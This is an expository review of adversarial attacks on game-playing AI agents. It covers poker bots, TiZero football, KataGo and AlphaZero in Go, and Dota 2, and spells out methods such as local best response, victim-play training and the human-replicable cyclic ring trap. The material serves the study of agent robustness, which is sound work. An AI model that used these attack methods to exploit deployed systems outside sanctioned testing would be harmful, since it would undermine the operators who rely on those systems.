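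Lisý and Bowling's attack, local best response, needs no training. It starts by treating all the hands the program could hold as equally likely. Each time the program acts, the attacker multiplies the probability of each hand by the chance that the program would have acted that way with it, and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Then the attacker picks whichever action has the highest expected value, on the assumption that nobody bets again:

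value of calling = w × pot − (1 − w) × c

value of raising by a = f × pot + (1 − f) × [w′ × (pot + a) − (1 − w′) × (c + a)]

Here w is the attacker's chance of winning the hand, c is the cost of calling, and f is the chance that the program folds to the raise. If the program doesn't fold, it is more likely to hold a good hand, so the attacker's chance of winning becomes w′. Folding is worth zero, and the attacker folds unless another action is worth more.

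This is feasible because there are only 1,326 possible two-card hands, and the attacker can query the program's strategy for each. By assuming the betting is over, the attacker can also deal out all the possible remaining cards and count the wins. There is no similar shortcut for estimating the outcome of an unfinished Go game, and Wang and colleagues note that the method's rules of thumb don't apply to Go. As with the attacks on Go programs, the attacker's average winnings are a lower bound on exploitability.

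A poker player who folds every hand loses only the forced bets, which average 0.75 big blinds per hand. This is a useful baseline for the table, which shows how many big blinds per hand local best response won from each program.

| Program | 56 bet sizes, all four rounds | 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | Two bet sizes, last two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 0.62 | 5.06 | 4.04 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 0.57 | 4.68 | 3.85 |
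| Slumbot 2016 | 0.76 | 3.76 | 4.02 |
| Act1 2016 | 2.43 | 3.30 | 2.60 |

Allowing for chance, every program lost at least 3.18 big blinds a hand to the opponent that beat it most heavily, more than four times what it would have lost by folding every hand. In matches against each other, the top three programs were within 0.024 big blinds a hand, so the competition was ranking programs by differences over a hundred times smaller than their weaknesses. The ranking also didn't match how exploitable the programs were, since Slumbot beat Act1 head to head but was more exploitable in these tests.

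The first column shows that an attack can fail to reveal an agent's weaknesses. Local best response is greedy, and it bet too early when it could bet from the start. Making it check or call for the first two rounds raised its winnings from Hyperborean 2013 about eightfold. The first version alone would have given no evidence that either Hyperborean agent was worse than always folding.

Most of the loss came from grouping the cards. The losses are still huge in the last column, which uses only pot-sized and all-in bets, even though the programs' small games almost always included those bets. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that kept every card distinct but considered only those two bet sizes. Within that restricted betting, an exact best response could win only 0.09 big blinds a hand, and local best response lost 0.54. When local best response could use more bet sizes, it won 2.40.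 The designers had stopped grouping cards but simplified the betting more crudely, which left the program weak against bet sizes it had not considered.

These programs date from 2013 to 2016, and methods have changed a lot since then. In *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) trained an agent for the full game by self-play on a single graphics processor, without choosing the bet sizes in advance. It plays on par with the latest Slumbot. This is an advance in training, but parity with Slumbot is a result against only one opponent, and results of that kind turned out to reveal very little in 2016.

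### Searching for bad situations in football

A trained adversary usually settles on one way of winning. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2025) describes MADRID, a method that instead collects many different situations in which an agent plays badly. Its target was TiZero, an agent that learned 11-against-11 simulated football through self-play and a hand-designed series of lessons. TiZero trained for 45 days on a large computing cluster and beat earlier agents by a wide margin.

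In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (MADRID; Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024), a situation consists of the starting coordinates of the ball and 20 players (the goalkeepers stay near their goals). MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells and, for each cell the ball can start in, keeps the worst situation found so far for TiZero. It does this separately for 51 reference teams, of which 48 are saved versions of TiZero and three are simple built-in bots.

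At each step, the search picks a stored situation, moves the players and the ball slightly at random, and plays out 128 time steps, compared with 3,000 in a full match. It scores the new situation by

regret = V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

V is +1 if the first-named team scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 if there's no goal. Regret is a reference team's result minus TiZero's result against itself from the same position, so a high regret means that the reference team did better. The subtraction is needed because a position where any team would concede doesn't show a weakness specific to TiZero. The search averages the regret over four repetitions, and the new situation replaces the stored one in its cell if its regret is higher.

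In random situations the average regret was slightly below zero, so TiZero was the better team overall. After the search, a nominally weaker team outperformed TiZero in about 90% of the stored situations, and the reference team scored in about 70%. These figures are probably somewhat inflated, because football in this simulator involves a lot of luck and a search that keeps the highest average of four attempts will keep some lucky results.

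The evidence for the errors is easier to trust, because one can watch them happen. TiZero often passed to players who were clearly offside, and sometimes shot into its own goal for no apparent reason. It shot from narrow angles when moving the ball a little would have helped, and it ignored teammates in better positions. Its players also sprinted all the time and defended by blocking instead of tackling, so an opponent could walk slowly past three of them and score.

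Most of the teams that exposed these errors were saved versions of TiZero. This is consistent with the agent losing skills during self-play, but each version may simply have different weaknesses.

Unlike an adversarial policy, MADRID can place the players anywhere on the pitch. It finds situations where the error e(s) in the earlier bound is large, but doesn't show that any opponent can make them frequent, which would mean a large q(s). Some of the situations may never arise from a normal kick-off. An adversary's win from the standard start proves that it can reach the victim's weak spot, but usually shows only one route there. MADRID is therefore better for finding out what is wrong with an agent, while a trained opponent is better for finding out whether somebody could exploit it. The slow runner comes closest to showing both, since an opponent can walk with the ball in any match.

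### Taking actions away

A more extreme attack changes the game itself. In *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026), the attacker chose the decision points at which to delete one of the victim's legal actions, without notifying the victim. The victim first trained normally. Then the two took turns learning, with the victim training for 500 hands between the attacker's updates.

The largest test was a simplified poker game with 40 cards and 5,531 distinct situations for the victim. Without interference the victim lost 0.09 chips a hand. Deleting actions at random raised the loss to 0.63, and the trained attacker raised it to 3.00. In a smaller version, Kujur made the random attacker interfere in exactly as many situations as the trained one, and the trained attacker still did over twice the damage (2.32 against 1.03). Choosing the right situations therefore matters more than how many there are.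 Kujur estimates the cost of forcing a move in situation h as roughly

ρ(h) × [Q(best action) − Q(forced action)]

where ρ(h) is how often the situation comes up and Q is the value of an action. A good attacker looks for situations that are both common and consequential.

The result held for five learning algorithms, including two forms of fictitious self-play, and in a small grid game where a prey tries to reach a goal. Removing the "up" move everywhere did not hurt the prey, which took another route, but removing the most important move at each point lowered the average score from +0.70 to −0.58.

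Kujur also reports that victims don't recover with further training, but this is weaker evidence of a blind spot than it seems, because even a perfect player would do worse with fewer options. One victim lost 0.58 a hand when Kujur switched on the deletions only after training, and 2.71 when it trained from scratch with the same kind of deletions. The loss was presumably larger because the opponent was also training and learned to punish a player who couldn't respond. Distinguishing a handicap from a failure to learn would require solving the altered game and comparing the victim's play with the best possible play.

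The games are also tiny, with at most five actions available at a time, and the attacker in the main experiments saw the victim's private cards. Hiding those cards weakened the attack but didn't stop it. Because this attacker isn't limited to legal moves, the study is more relevant to broken equipment or withdrawn permissions than to clever opponents.

### Were the victims just weak?

The victims' weakness may explain a good deal of these results. The kicker, for example, fails to score a third of the time even against a motionless goalkeeper. Wang and colleagues describe the earlier robot victims as subhuman and point out that in such simulations an adversary can often win by causing only small changes to the victim's actions. A humanoid that takes one bad step may fall over. Gleave and colleagues listed as limitations that they had used only one family of contests and that the adversary's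 movements fed almost directly into the victim's input.

General weakness doesn't explain the results. The runner that lost to an opponent lying on the floor beat a trained blocker more often than not, and it would have beaten the opponent on the floor if it hadn't been able to see it. The poker programs were among the best of their day.

Competitive training also seems to have made agents somewhat more robust. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares an agent trained in single-player mode with agents trained against other learners in the fighting game Street Fighter. When a new opponent was trained against each frozen agent in turn, the single-player agent was easier to exploit than almost all the others, but none of the competitive methods reliably produced an agent that was hard to exploit.

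None of these experiments could rule out that the blind spots would disappear with enough skill. Self-play might remove the easy mistakes only once an agent is far better than any human. Testing this required an indisputably strong victim in a game where one slightly odd move doesn't make the player fall over, so researchers turned to AlphaZero-style programs and KataGo.

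## Trained attacks on superhuman Go programs

Wang and colleagues trained two adversaries against KataGo. The pass adversary gets KataGo to end the game too early, and it stops working once KataGo searches even a little. The cyclic adversary, which captures ring-shaped groups of stones, won most of its games at every amount of search they tried.

### Learning to beat one opponent

Both adversaries learned through victim-play instead of self-play. Each played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

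The adversary's network starts with random weights because an attacker with gray-box access has no weights to copy. A random start also makes training more likely to find a weakness than to produce another strong Go player. The network has six blocks of layers, compared with KataGo's 40, and needs about a fiftieth of the computation to evaluate a position.

A random network loses almost every game to a strong opponent, so it learns very little from wins and losses alone. Wang and colleagues addressed this by keeping KataGo's extra training targets, such as predicting who will own each point at the end of the game, which are informative even in a lost game. They also used a curriculum that began with weaker victims.

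The pass adversary trained against a curriculum of six KataGo networks, none of which used search. The earliest came from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, and the last was the strongest that Wang and colleagues could reliably rate. The adversary moved to the next network once it was winning more than half its games.

The cyclic adversary trained against eleven networks playing without search, starting with a much weaker one and working up to the strongest. It then trained against the strongest network as that network's search increased from two visits per move to 131,072. The adversary had to win three quarters of its games before each increase.

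### Predicting the victim's replies

An ordinary tree search uses the player's own network to predict both sides' moves. That makes sense in self-play, where the opponent has the same network, but the adversary's network would predict KataGo's moves poorly. Wang and colleagues therefore changed the search to use KataGo's network on KataGo's turns, sampling each move from the policy head's probabilities. On the adversary's turns, the search picks moves with the same kind of formula that KataGo's search uses.

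The search's averages and counts also leave out positions where it is the victim's turn, unless the game has ended there. This is presumably because the adversary's network has trained only on its own turns.

Suppose the adversary can set a trap that has one escape, and it loses if the victim finds the escape but wins otherwise. An ordinary search would rate the trap as nearly worthless, because it assumes a competent defence. If KataGo's policy head gives the escape a probability of 3%, the adversarial search gives the trap about a 97% chance of winning. The adversary can therefore learn moves that work very well against KataGo, even though they are terrible against a sensible opponent.

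This sampling method models KataGo perfectly only when KataGo plays without search. With search, KataGo finds some escapes that its policy head would miss. Wang and colleagues also built a recursive version, which simulates a new KataGo search at each of the victim's turns in the tree. It is more accurate but takes far more compute, because it multiplies the adversary's number of visits by the victim's. An adversary with 600 visits facing a victim with 4,096 would need about 2.5 million visits for a single move.

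The extra accuracy greatly helped the pass adversary. Against KataGo with eight visits, it won 15% of games with sampling and 88% with the recursive search. The final cyclic adversary did so well with sampling that the recursive search did not improve its results, at least up to 128 victim visits, where the computation became impractical.

### The pass attack

The pass adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search. Its training took 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13% of KataGo's.

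The adversary takes one corner for itself and scatters stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo is far stronger. KataGo could capture those stones but passes instead. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. Under automatic scoring, KataGo gets no points for the empty area around the scattered stones, while the adversary's corner counts in full because it contains no KataGo stones.

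Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games, and KataGo passed and lost in 247. After KataGo played its final stone, its value head always put its chance of winning above 99.5%. On average, KataGo predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one pass away from losing by about 86.

The adversary's much smaller network predicted the final score with a typical error of under two points, compared with over 220 for KataGo. This shows that a neural network can learn to judge such positions. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo failed because these games look so different from the ones it trained on.

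The exploit hardly requires a trained adversary. One of KataGo's earlier networks, playing without search, lost every game to a program that placed stones at random. The strongest network lost 45% of its games as Black to a program that played random moves near the edge of the board. When these simple programs won, it was usually because of White's komi. They had little success once KataGo used at least four visits, and even the trained pass adversary could not exploit it at 32 visits.

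Wang and colleagues then blocked the attack with a hard-coded rule that lets KataGo pass only when it has no legal moves outside its own pass-alive territory, roughly the area enclosed by groups the opponent could never capture. The rule barely changed KataGo's ordinary strength, and the pass adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

The patch also created a new weakness. In a seki, where moving first loses stones, passing is often best. The patched KataGo could not pass while it had other legal moves, and another adversary learned to set up sekis and wait. In one such position, KataGo would have won by 8.5 points by passing, but the patch forced it to move and it lost by 25.5. This adversary lost to the unpatched program.

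### The dispute over scoring

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, object that the pass attack depends on counting dead stones, which people normally remove before scoring. KataGo wins these games under what they call "realistic judgments".

Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under the rules it was trained on and configured to use. Its training used automatic scoring, with no agreement about dead stones, at least as often as any other rule set. KataGo's optional settings for more human-like play, including one that encourages passing when the game looks finished, were switched off.

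The reply establishes that KataGo made a mistake, since a program playing correctly under the rules it had been given would have captured a few more stones before passing. But Lan and colleagues are right that the mistake is little evidence of how well KataGo plays Go as people play it, and a few dozen visits of search are enough to prevent it. If Wang and colleagues had stopped there, they would have shown only a minor flaw in how KataGo ends games.

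The objection doesn't apply to the cyclic attack. The adversary trained against the patched KataGo, which plays on until almost nothing is left to decide. The adversary wins by capturing stones, and Wang and colleagues checked that it wasn't winning any games through early passes.

### The cyclic attack

The table shows how often the cyclic adversary beat the strongest rated KataGo network. The adversary used 600 visits a move throughout.

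| KataGo's visits per move | Passing rule | Games | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | on | 1,048 | 100% |
| 1 (no search) | off | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | on | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | off | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | off | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | off | 50 | 72% |

The last two rows are less precise than the others. With 50 games, the 95% confidence interval for the 72% figure runs from about 58% to 84%. KataGo also needed 1,024 parallel search threads to finish the ten million visits in a reasonable time, which tends to make it play worse than it would with the same number of visits on one thread. Even so, KataGo at this setting is far stronger than any human in ordinary play.

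Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of Wang and colleagues' estimate of the compute used to train KataGo. That estimate is a lower bound, so the true share is probably smaller. Most of the adversary's compute went to running KataGo's search in the later stages of the curriculum, and the adversary played less than 2% as many training games as KataGo had. An earlier version trained with about half as much compute won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits.

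The adversary used other attacks before it learned to attack rings. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, examined games from throughout its training. At first it beat only the weakest network, capturing groups without a clear plan. Later it led KataGo to build a large group with few liberties, surrounded by single stones that KataGo could capture at any time. KataGo often filled one of the group's last two liberties to connect it to another group, and the adversary then captured both.

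That attack almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits, because KataGo only had to look about one move ahead to see the capture. About halfway through training, the adversary switched mainly to rings. It didn't consistently beat KataGo playing with search until near the end of training, when its traps took more moves to close.

### How KataGo loses a ring

Pelrine also analysed one game in detail, with the patched KataGo playing Black at 1,600 visits a move. The adversary opened badly, and KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances passed 90% before move 10. A strong human would also have expected to win from there.

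At move 20 the adversary began to build a small, square group of stones in the top left. This group was dead by normal standards. Elsewhere the adversary stayed close to the edge, which let KataGo build a strong position in the centre. This may have helped the attack, since KataGo tends to leave moves unanswered in areas where it is already strong.

From move 74, the adversary used its "dead" stones as bait. Over more than 100 moves, KataGo surrounded them with a chain of stones that closed into a ring. Meanwhile, the adversary surrounded the ring from outside. Such a ring is safe only if it can capture the stones inside, connect to another safe group or make two eyes. If it runs out of liberties first, the adversary captures it and the stones in the middle survive.

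Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. Pelrine thought someone who had played Go for a few months might have found it. KataGo played elsewhere, and after the adversary's next move the ring was lost. The game went on for another 109 moves, but KataGo could not recover.

KataGo's estimates typically stay above 99% for most of a game like this, then collapse, often just one move before the adversary captures the ring. In some games they swing back and forth before settling on a loss. The adversary's estimates change much more gradually and are less confident.

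The adversary usually wins or loses by a wide margin. Wang and colleagues' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, includes ten sample games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight, seven of them by more than 100 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points. It gives up most of the board to set its trap, so it has almost nothing left if KataGo escapes.

### How much more search helps

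The adversary's win rate falls as KataGo searches more, but this doesn't prove that KataGo evaluates rings more accurately. The adversary predicts KataGo's replies as if KataGo weren't searching, so its predictions get worse as the search grows. More search might also make KataGo less likely to build a ring.

To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues took ten positions from games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the cyclic adversary. Each position was KataGo's last chance to win, and at 1,600 visits it had chosen a losing move in all ten. It found a winning move in two of them at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000, seven at 250,000 and eight at 500,000. More search therefore improves KataGo's judgement of rings, although ten hand-picked positions can't show by how much in general.

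The adversary adapted to deeper search by making its traps longer. The ring could survive for an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save it in 25 wins by the earlier version, and 8.4 moves in 25 wins by the final version against KataGo with ten million visits. KataGo has to look further ahead to see the capture, and its network keeps rating the positions in between as safe.

Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo one billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with one million visits. It still chose a losing move in all five. Computer tournaments typically use around a hundredth as many visits as this test, so search alone is not a practical solution.

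The reported win rates also understate the problem. In 50 games against KataGo at one million visits, the adversary lost nine, five of them after making a mistake in a winning position. The recursive search would have avoided all five mistakes. Simulating ten visits of KataGo's search was enough in two of the positions, and 100 visits were enough in a third. If the adversary had won those five games, its win rate would have been 92% instead of 82%.

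Giving the adversary more search of its own didn't have the same benefit. It did best with 128 to 600 visits, and more may have made it worse. The adversary seems to gain more from predicting KataGo's replies accurately than from searching further ahead.

### Who else the adversaries can beat

The novice who beat the cyclic adversary also beat the pass adversary by an overwhelming margin. The pass adversary's skill was specific even to particular versions of KataGo. As it trained against the latest network, its win rate against an older one fell to about 22%.

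The cyclic adversary transferred better. After training against the strongest network, it also beat the older network that had started the pass adversary's curriculum. But it did much worse against the very early network that had started its own curriculum. Its results against that network had begun to decline before it switched to rings, when it was attacking large groups of other shapes as well. Pelrine found no sign that the weaker network understood those earlier traps. Like a human beginner, it made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, and some of them happened to save the large group.

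The older network's losses to the ring attack are some evidence against the idea that KataGo once knew how to handle rings and later forgot. But one older network isn't enough to rule that idea out, especially since Pelrine's analysis doesn't explain how the very early network coped with rings.

Wang and colleagues also tested the cyclic adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits a move and ELF OpenGo used 80,000. The adversary chose its moves as if it were playing KataGo.

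These rates are far too low to give a useful lower bound on exploitability, since an opponent that loses 94% of its games has a payoff of −0.88. They are still informative because the adversary plays at a novice's level, and even the best human players almost never beat these programs. Thirteen wins are very hard to explain unless the other programs share some of KataGo's weakness.

Nobody had trained an adversary against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo, so the rates don't show that either is safer than KataGo. The samples are also too small to show which of the two is more vulnerable. Pelrine later beat Leela Zero by hand with the cyclic attack, which is stronger evidence that the programs share the weakness.

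### A trained attack on AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues used a very similar method against a faithful reproduction of AlphaZero. Their adversary also used the victim's policy head to predict its replies during search.

They first attacked two versions of AlphaZero at 800 visits without a curriculum. One version's value head learned from the final result of each game, and the other's learned from an estimate 25 steps later. The version that learned from final results won only 23% of games between the two, but the adversary beat it about 20% of the time and the other version about 40% of the time. A developer who picked the winner of their head-to-head games would have chosen the more exploitable version.

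That comparison is unreliable because both figures are lower bounds. When Timbers and colleagues added a curriculum that raised AlphaZero's search in steps from 1 visit to 800, the adversary's win rate rose to around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the same results as 90% without search and 65% at 800 visits. Either way, the first attacks missed most of the weakness, and a better attack might have changed which version looked safer.

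The main uncertainty is how strong this AlphaZero was, because it is proprietary and has never played a rated match against people. Wang and colleagues used three chains of comparisons to estimate its strength at 800 visits, and the estimates ranged from the level of the top 300 human players to slightly above the best. Timbers and colleagues also didn't report matches between the adversary and weaker players, so it is harder to tell whether the adversary had found a blind spot or just played better Go. But the result makes it less likely that the problem lies in a detail of KataGo's design.

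### Adding meaningless stones

Lan and colleagues looked for blind spots without training an opponent. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that shouldn't matter, such as a stone deep inside territory that one side already controls. They then checked whether the program's judgement changed.

KataGo, run with 800 visits, served as the examiner for deciding which stones were meaningless. A stone qualified only if adding it changed the examiner's estimated chance of winning by no more than 0.1 compared with passing. A value attack succeeded if the program under test judged the original position correctly but was wrong by at least 0.5 after the change. A policy attack succeeded if the change made the program choose a move that lowered its chance of winning by at least 0.5.

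A typical game gave about 600,000 altered positions to check, and running the examiner on all of them would have taken far too long. Lan and colleagues first ran the program under test, which took less compute, and discarded every position where its estimate hadn't moved enough for an attack to succeed. This removed over 99% of the positions.

The table shows the share of 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games in which researchers found at least one successful attack on KataGo by adding up to two stones.

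| KataGo's visits | Value attack | Policy attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

An attack needed to find only one bad position among hundreds of thousands, so these figures don't show that KataGo usually errs when a stone is added. The errors were often obvious, though. Three amateur players quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of a sample of 100 cases. Given the original best move as a hint, they could also see that KataGo's new move was wrong in every case where it hadn't searched and in 70% of the cases where it had.

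Part of the problem was that the added stones appeared in KataGo's input as the latest moves. When Lan and colleagues averaged the network's policy over the normal move order and a rearranged one, the success rate of one-stone policy attacks on KataGo without search fell from 84% to 58%. Wang and colleagues make the related criticism that the altered history implies KataGo has just chosen a pointless move, which it might never do in a real game.

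Lan and colleagues show that KataGo's judgement can be fragile in positions close to normal ones, but they acknowledge that they couldn't steer a program into these positions during play. They measured success rates only up to 50 visits, although one of their examples fooled a program using 100. The cyclic adversary starts from an empty board and reaches its winning positions with legal moves, even when KataGo uses millions of visits.

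### Every imperfect player loses to something

Wang and colleagues accept that KataGo must have weak spots. But that gave no reason to expect that a 17 kyu player would beat it almost every time, or that a six-block network could learn how to do so.

The adversary has found a type of position that KataGo misjudges, and it can reach such positions by many routes rather than by replaying one memorised game. KataGo's moves are partly random, yet the adversary won as both Black and White, on boards of 12 by 12 and larger, and against KataGo using very different amounts of search. People can also learn the strategy, which would be unlikely if it depended on one exact sequence of moves.

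The objection is more convincing as a warning against comparing Go programs with people. Strong human players avoid this particular mistake, but nobody can stop a professional from learning and then play a million games against them to see which other attacks might work. KataGo's mistake also took unusual effort to find. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited it this way.

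## People who beat self-play programs with unusual play

People could copy the cyclic adversary's attack once its games were available. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the game records and then attacked several programs without computer help during play.

### The cyclic attack by hand

Pelrine is a strong player but not a professional. A February 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, puts him at about 6 dan amateur, roughly equivalent to an international master in chess. In ordinary play he would have almost no chance against the programs he attacked.

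The table combines the results that Wang and colleagues report with those in *Human games*, the team's online collection of game records.

| Opponent | Conditions | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005 | even games | won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 | giving it 3, 5 and 9 handicap stones | won in all cases |
| KataGo | 100,000 visits per move | won (number of attempts not stated) |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits per move | won (number of attempts not stated) |
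| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits per move | won 6 of 9 |

JBXKata005, a customised KataGo run by someone outside the team, was the strongest program available at the time on KGS, a public Go server. Pelrine won 14 of his 15 games against it. In the game he lost, he still captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. Fifteen games is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for his win rate runs from 68% to almost 100%, but even 68% is very high for an amateur.

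His game against KataGo at 100,000 visits shows how a person can carry out the attack. By move 36 he had set up a small group for KataGo to surround. By move 95 he had arranged the position so that filling the gap in KataGo's ring around that group really was its best move. At move 122 his stones enclosed the ring from outside, but he still had to make the capture certain before KataGo defended. KataGo resigned at move 210, when it could no longer save any of its stones in that part of the board.

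The LessWrong post gives a recipe based on games like this. Among other things, it advises attackers to start filling the ring's liberties even if they would lose the race by a normal count, because KataGo will often play small moves elsewhere when it should be fighting. The recipe still takes a lot of skill, because the attacker has to stop the ring from connecting to safety and hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. The post tells readers that they probably can't do it themselves.

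Pelrine seems to have learned a general idea that works against more than one network. The KataGo network he beat at 100,000 visits was a new one that David Wu, KataGo's creator, had trained for a tournament. Against Leela Zero, he won two thirds of his games at 4,096 visits, while the trained adversary had won only 6% at up to 40,000. The comparison is rough because the visit counts differ. Still, Pelrine had the advantage of being able to respond to how Leela Zero played, while the adversary kept choosing moves as if Leela Zero would play like KataGo.

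He also needed neither gray-box access nor many practice games. Wang and colleagues conclude that someone could work out an attack on an open-source program and then use it against a closed one.

### Replications and Ke Jie's remarks

Other players have since used the cyclic attack to beat KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, according to Wang and colleagues. FineArt belongs to the Chinese company Tencent, and its network isn't public. A member of the team wrote in a reply to the LessWrong post that someone on the Chinese video site Bilibili appeared to have beaten several versions of KataGo after giving them nine stones. The MetaFilter post *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* (2023) describes how Nick Sibicky, a popular Go teacher on YouTube, was demonstrating the attack against a top program by April 2023.

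These replications matter because Pelrine had helped to analyse the original attack and might have been unusually good at using it. They are less useful for estimating how often the attack succeeds, since we don't know how many times people tried it and lost.

In August 2026 Ke Jie, an eight-time world Go champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that people can now beat the best programs. According to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a post on a Chinese news site, he said you win by pretending to be an idiot. He said that researchers had used a very weak program to beat strong ones, and that people then found they could do the same. By his account, they play messy moves, and the program follows along and is slowly worn down, even when it starts with a nine-stone advantage. Ke had previously said he would have little confidence against a top program even with a three-stone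 advantage.

This almost certainly describes the adversary and the cyclic attack. Ke didn't report any games of his own, so his remarks are evidence that the exploit is well known among top players, but they aren't another replication of it. He also said he would definitely have beaten AlphaGo in 2017 if he had known about the bug. That is plausible because many similar programs share the weakness, but nobody outside DeepMind could test that version of AlphaGo.

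The cyclic attack includes moves that look bad to a Go player, but they all help to build one particular trap, so "playing badly" is a misleading summary. Random moves rarely beat KataGo once it searches even a little.

### Shin Jin-seo's match with KataGo

Shin's match in July 2026 was much more conventional. 정 (2026) explains in *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간 [세계바둑산책⑧]* that the organisers gave him two stones because they accepted that KataGo was stronger. Shin had five hours per game, followed by 30-second countdowns. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking.

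The second game took four hours and 50 minutes and lasted nearly 300 moves. At 20 seconds a move, KataGo used at most about 50 minutes of that, so Shin used about four hours. We can't convert KataGo's 20 seconds into visits without knowing the hardware.

| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo won; Shin resigned after 245 moves |
| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points |
| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points |

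천 (2026) reports in *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다* that KataGo surprised Shin with an early move in the first game and beat him badly. Shin won the second game with a strategy he had been preparing for over a month, which was to settle large areas early and keep his starting lead. This nearly failed, and he said afterwards that at one point mid-game he had thought he was losing.

The third game had few large fights. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) connects this to Shin's stated plan to avoid fights and take secure territory. He attacked at move 80, built a large position from the top of the board into the centre, and turned it into points.

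Shin tried to leave KataGo as little to fight over as possible, which is very different from the cyclic attack, where Pelrine deliberately starts a huge fight around a ring of stones. There is no captured ring in the reports, and the narrow margins of Shin's two wins also make one unlikely.

Shin's play has one possible link to a known weakness. He opened the second game with the Flying Dagger, a long and complicated corner sequence. In the LessWrong discussion, a member of Wang and colleagues' team listed this sequence among older weaknesses of Go programs, but added that developers had already trained programs like KataGo to handle it. 羊城晚报 gives a different reason for Shin's choice: the sequence fills a large part of the board early, which leaves less room for a comeback. Nothing in the reports suggests that KataGo made a mistake in the opening, though ruling that out would take a move-by-move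 analysis.

The final margins suggest that KataGo still outplayed Shin in the games it lost. Shin's two-stone handicap was worth roughly 17 to 18.5 points. He finished 4.5 points ahead in one win and 11.5 in the other, so KataGo gained about 13 points in the first and 7 in the second. These gains somewhat exaggerate how much better KataGo played, because a player who is ahead will often give up a few points for safety.

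Even so, the result surprised people. 观察者网 cites Korean press reports that KataGo had dominated earlier two-stone games against professionals, and that most observers thought one win would be a good result for Shin. Three games are too few to show that he would usually win with two stones.

PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* wrongly calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo. Pelrine and others had beaten it years earlier without a handicap. IT之家's *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026) more carefully calls him the first professional to beat it with a two-stone handicap in an official match.

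### Two stones received, nine stones given

The handicap a player needs for an even chance is usually a reasonable estimate of how much weaker that player is in general strength. Shin's match suggests that KataGo, under those time limits, was about two stones stronger than the best human.

By the same reasoning, Pelrine, who won while giving KataGo nine stones, should be at least nine stones stronger than KataGo and about eleven stones stronger than Shin. That is ridiculous, because top professionals are much stronger than Pelrine, and any of them starting with nine stones would beat practically anyone. The two matches used different versions of KataGo on different hardware, but that can't explain a gap of this size.

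Pelrine's win after giving KataGo a nine-stone handicap shows how much KataGo can lose through one mistake. The trained adversary usually won by more than 100 points when it captured a ring, which is enough to cancel a huge early lead. The handicap made the attack a little harder because KataGo's extra stones surrounded Pelrine's inner group from the start. Even after he had enclosed the ring, KataGo could easily have saved it, but it missed every chance.

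Shin's handicap mostly measures ranking, in the earlier split between ranking and cycles, because both sides were trying to play good Go in the usual sense. Pelrine's result comes almost entirely from cycles. A program could therefore become two stones stronger in ordinary play and still lose to Pelrine, even with a nine-stone start. It could also learn to defend its rings without changing its results against Shin.

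### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

Pelrine needed a trained adversary to find the weakness, but in some video games, people quickly found weaknesses in self-play programs on their own.

OpenAI's 2017 program for the battle game Dota 2 learned by self-play and beat several of the world's best professionals at a simplified one-on-one version, in which a player wins by killing the opponent's hero twice or destroying a tower. OpenAI also let many people play the program to look for exploits. Its post *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes the strangest successful strategy, which was to ignore the program and get the computer-controlled soldiers on its side to chase the player just as they appeared. Several dozen soldiers ended up following the player around the map, and the program's undefended tower eventually fell.

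Other players bought items that made their hero faster than the program's, which let them get an early kill. A few very skilled players also killed the program at the start by landing several difficult attacks in a row, which looks more like better play than an exploit. Before the public matches, the professional Pajkatt had won a game with an unusual choice of items, and OpenAI responded by adding those items to the program's training.

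The soldier trick is a lot like the cyclic attack. It uses legal moves, looks pointless to a normal player, and creates a situation that would rarely have come up when the program played itself. But players found it in days rather than years.

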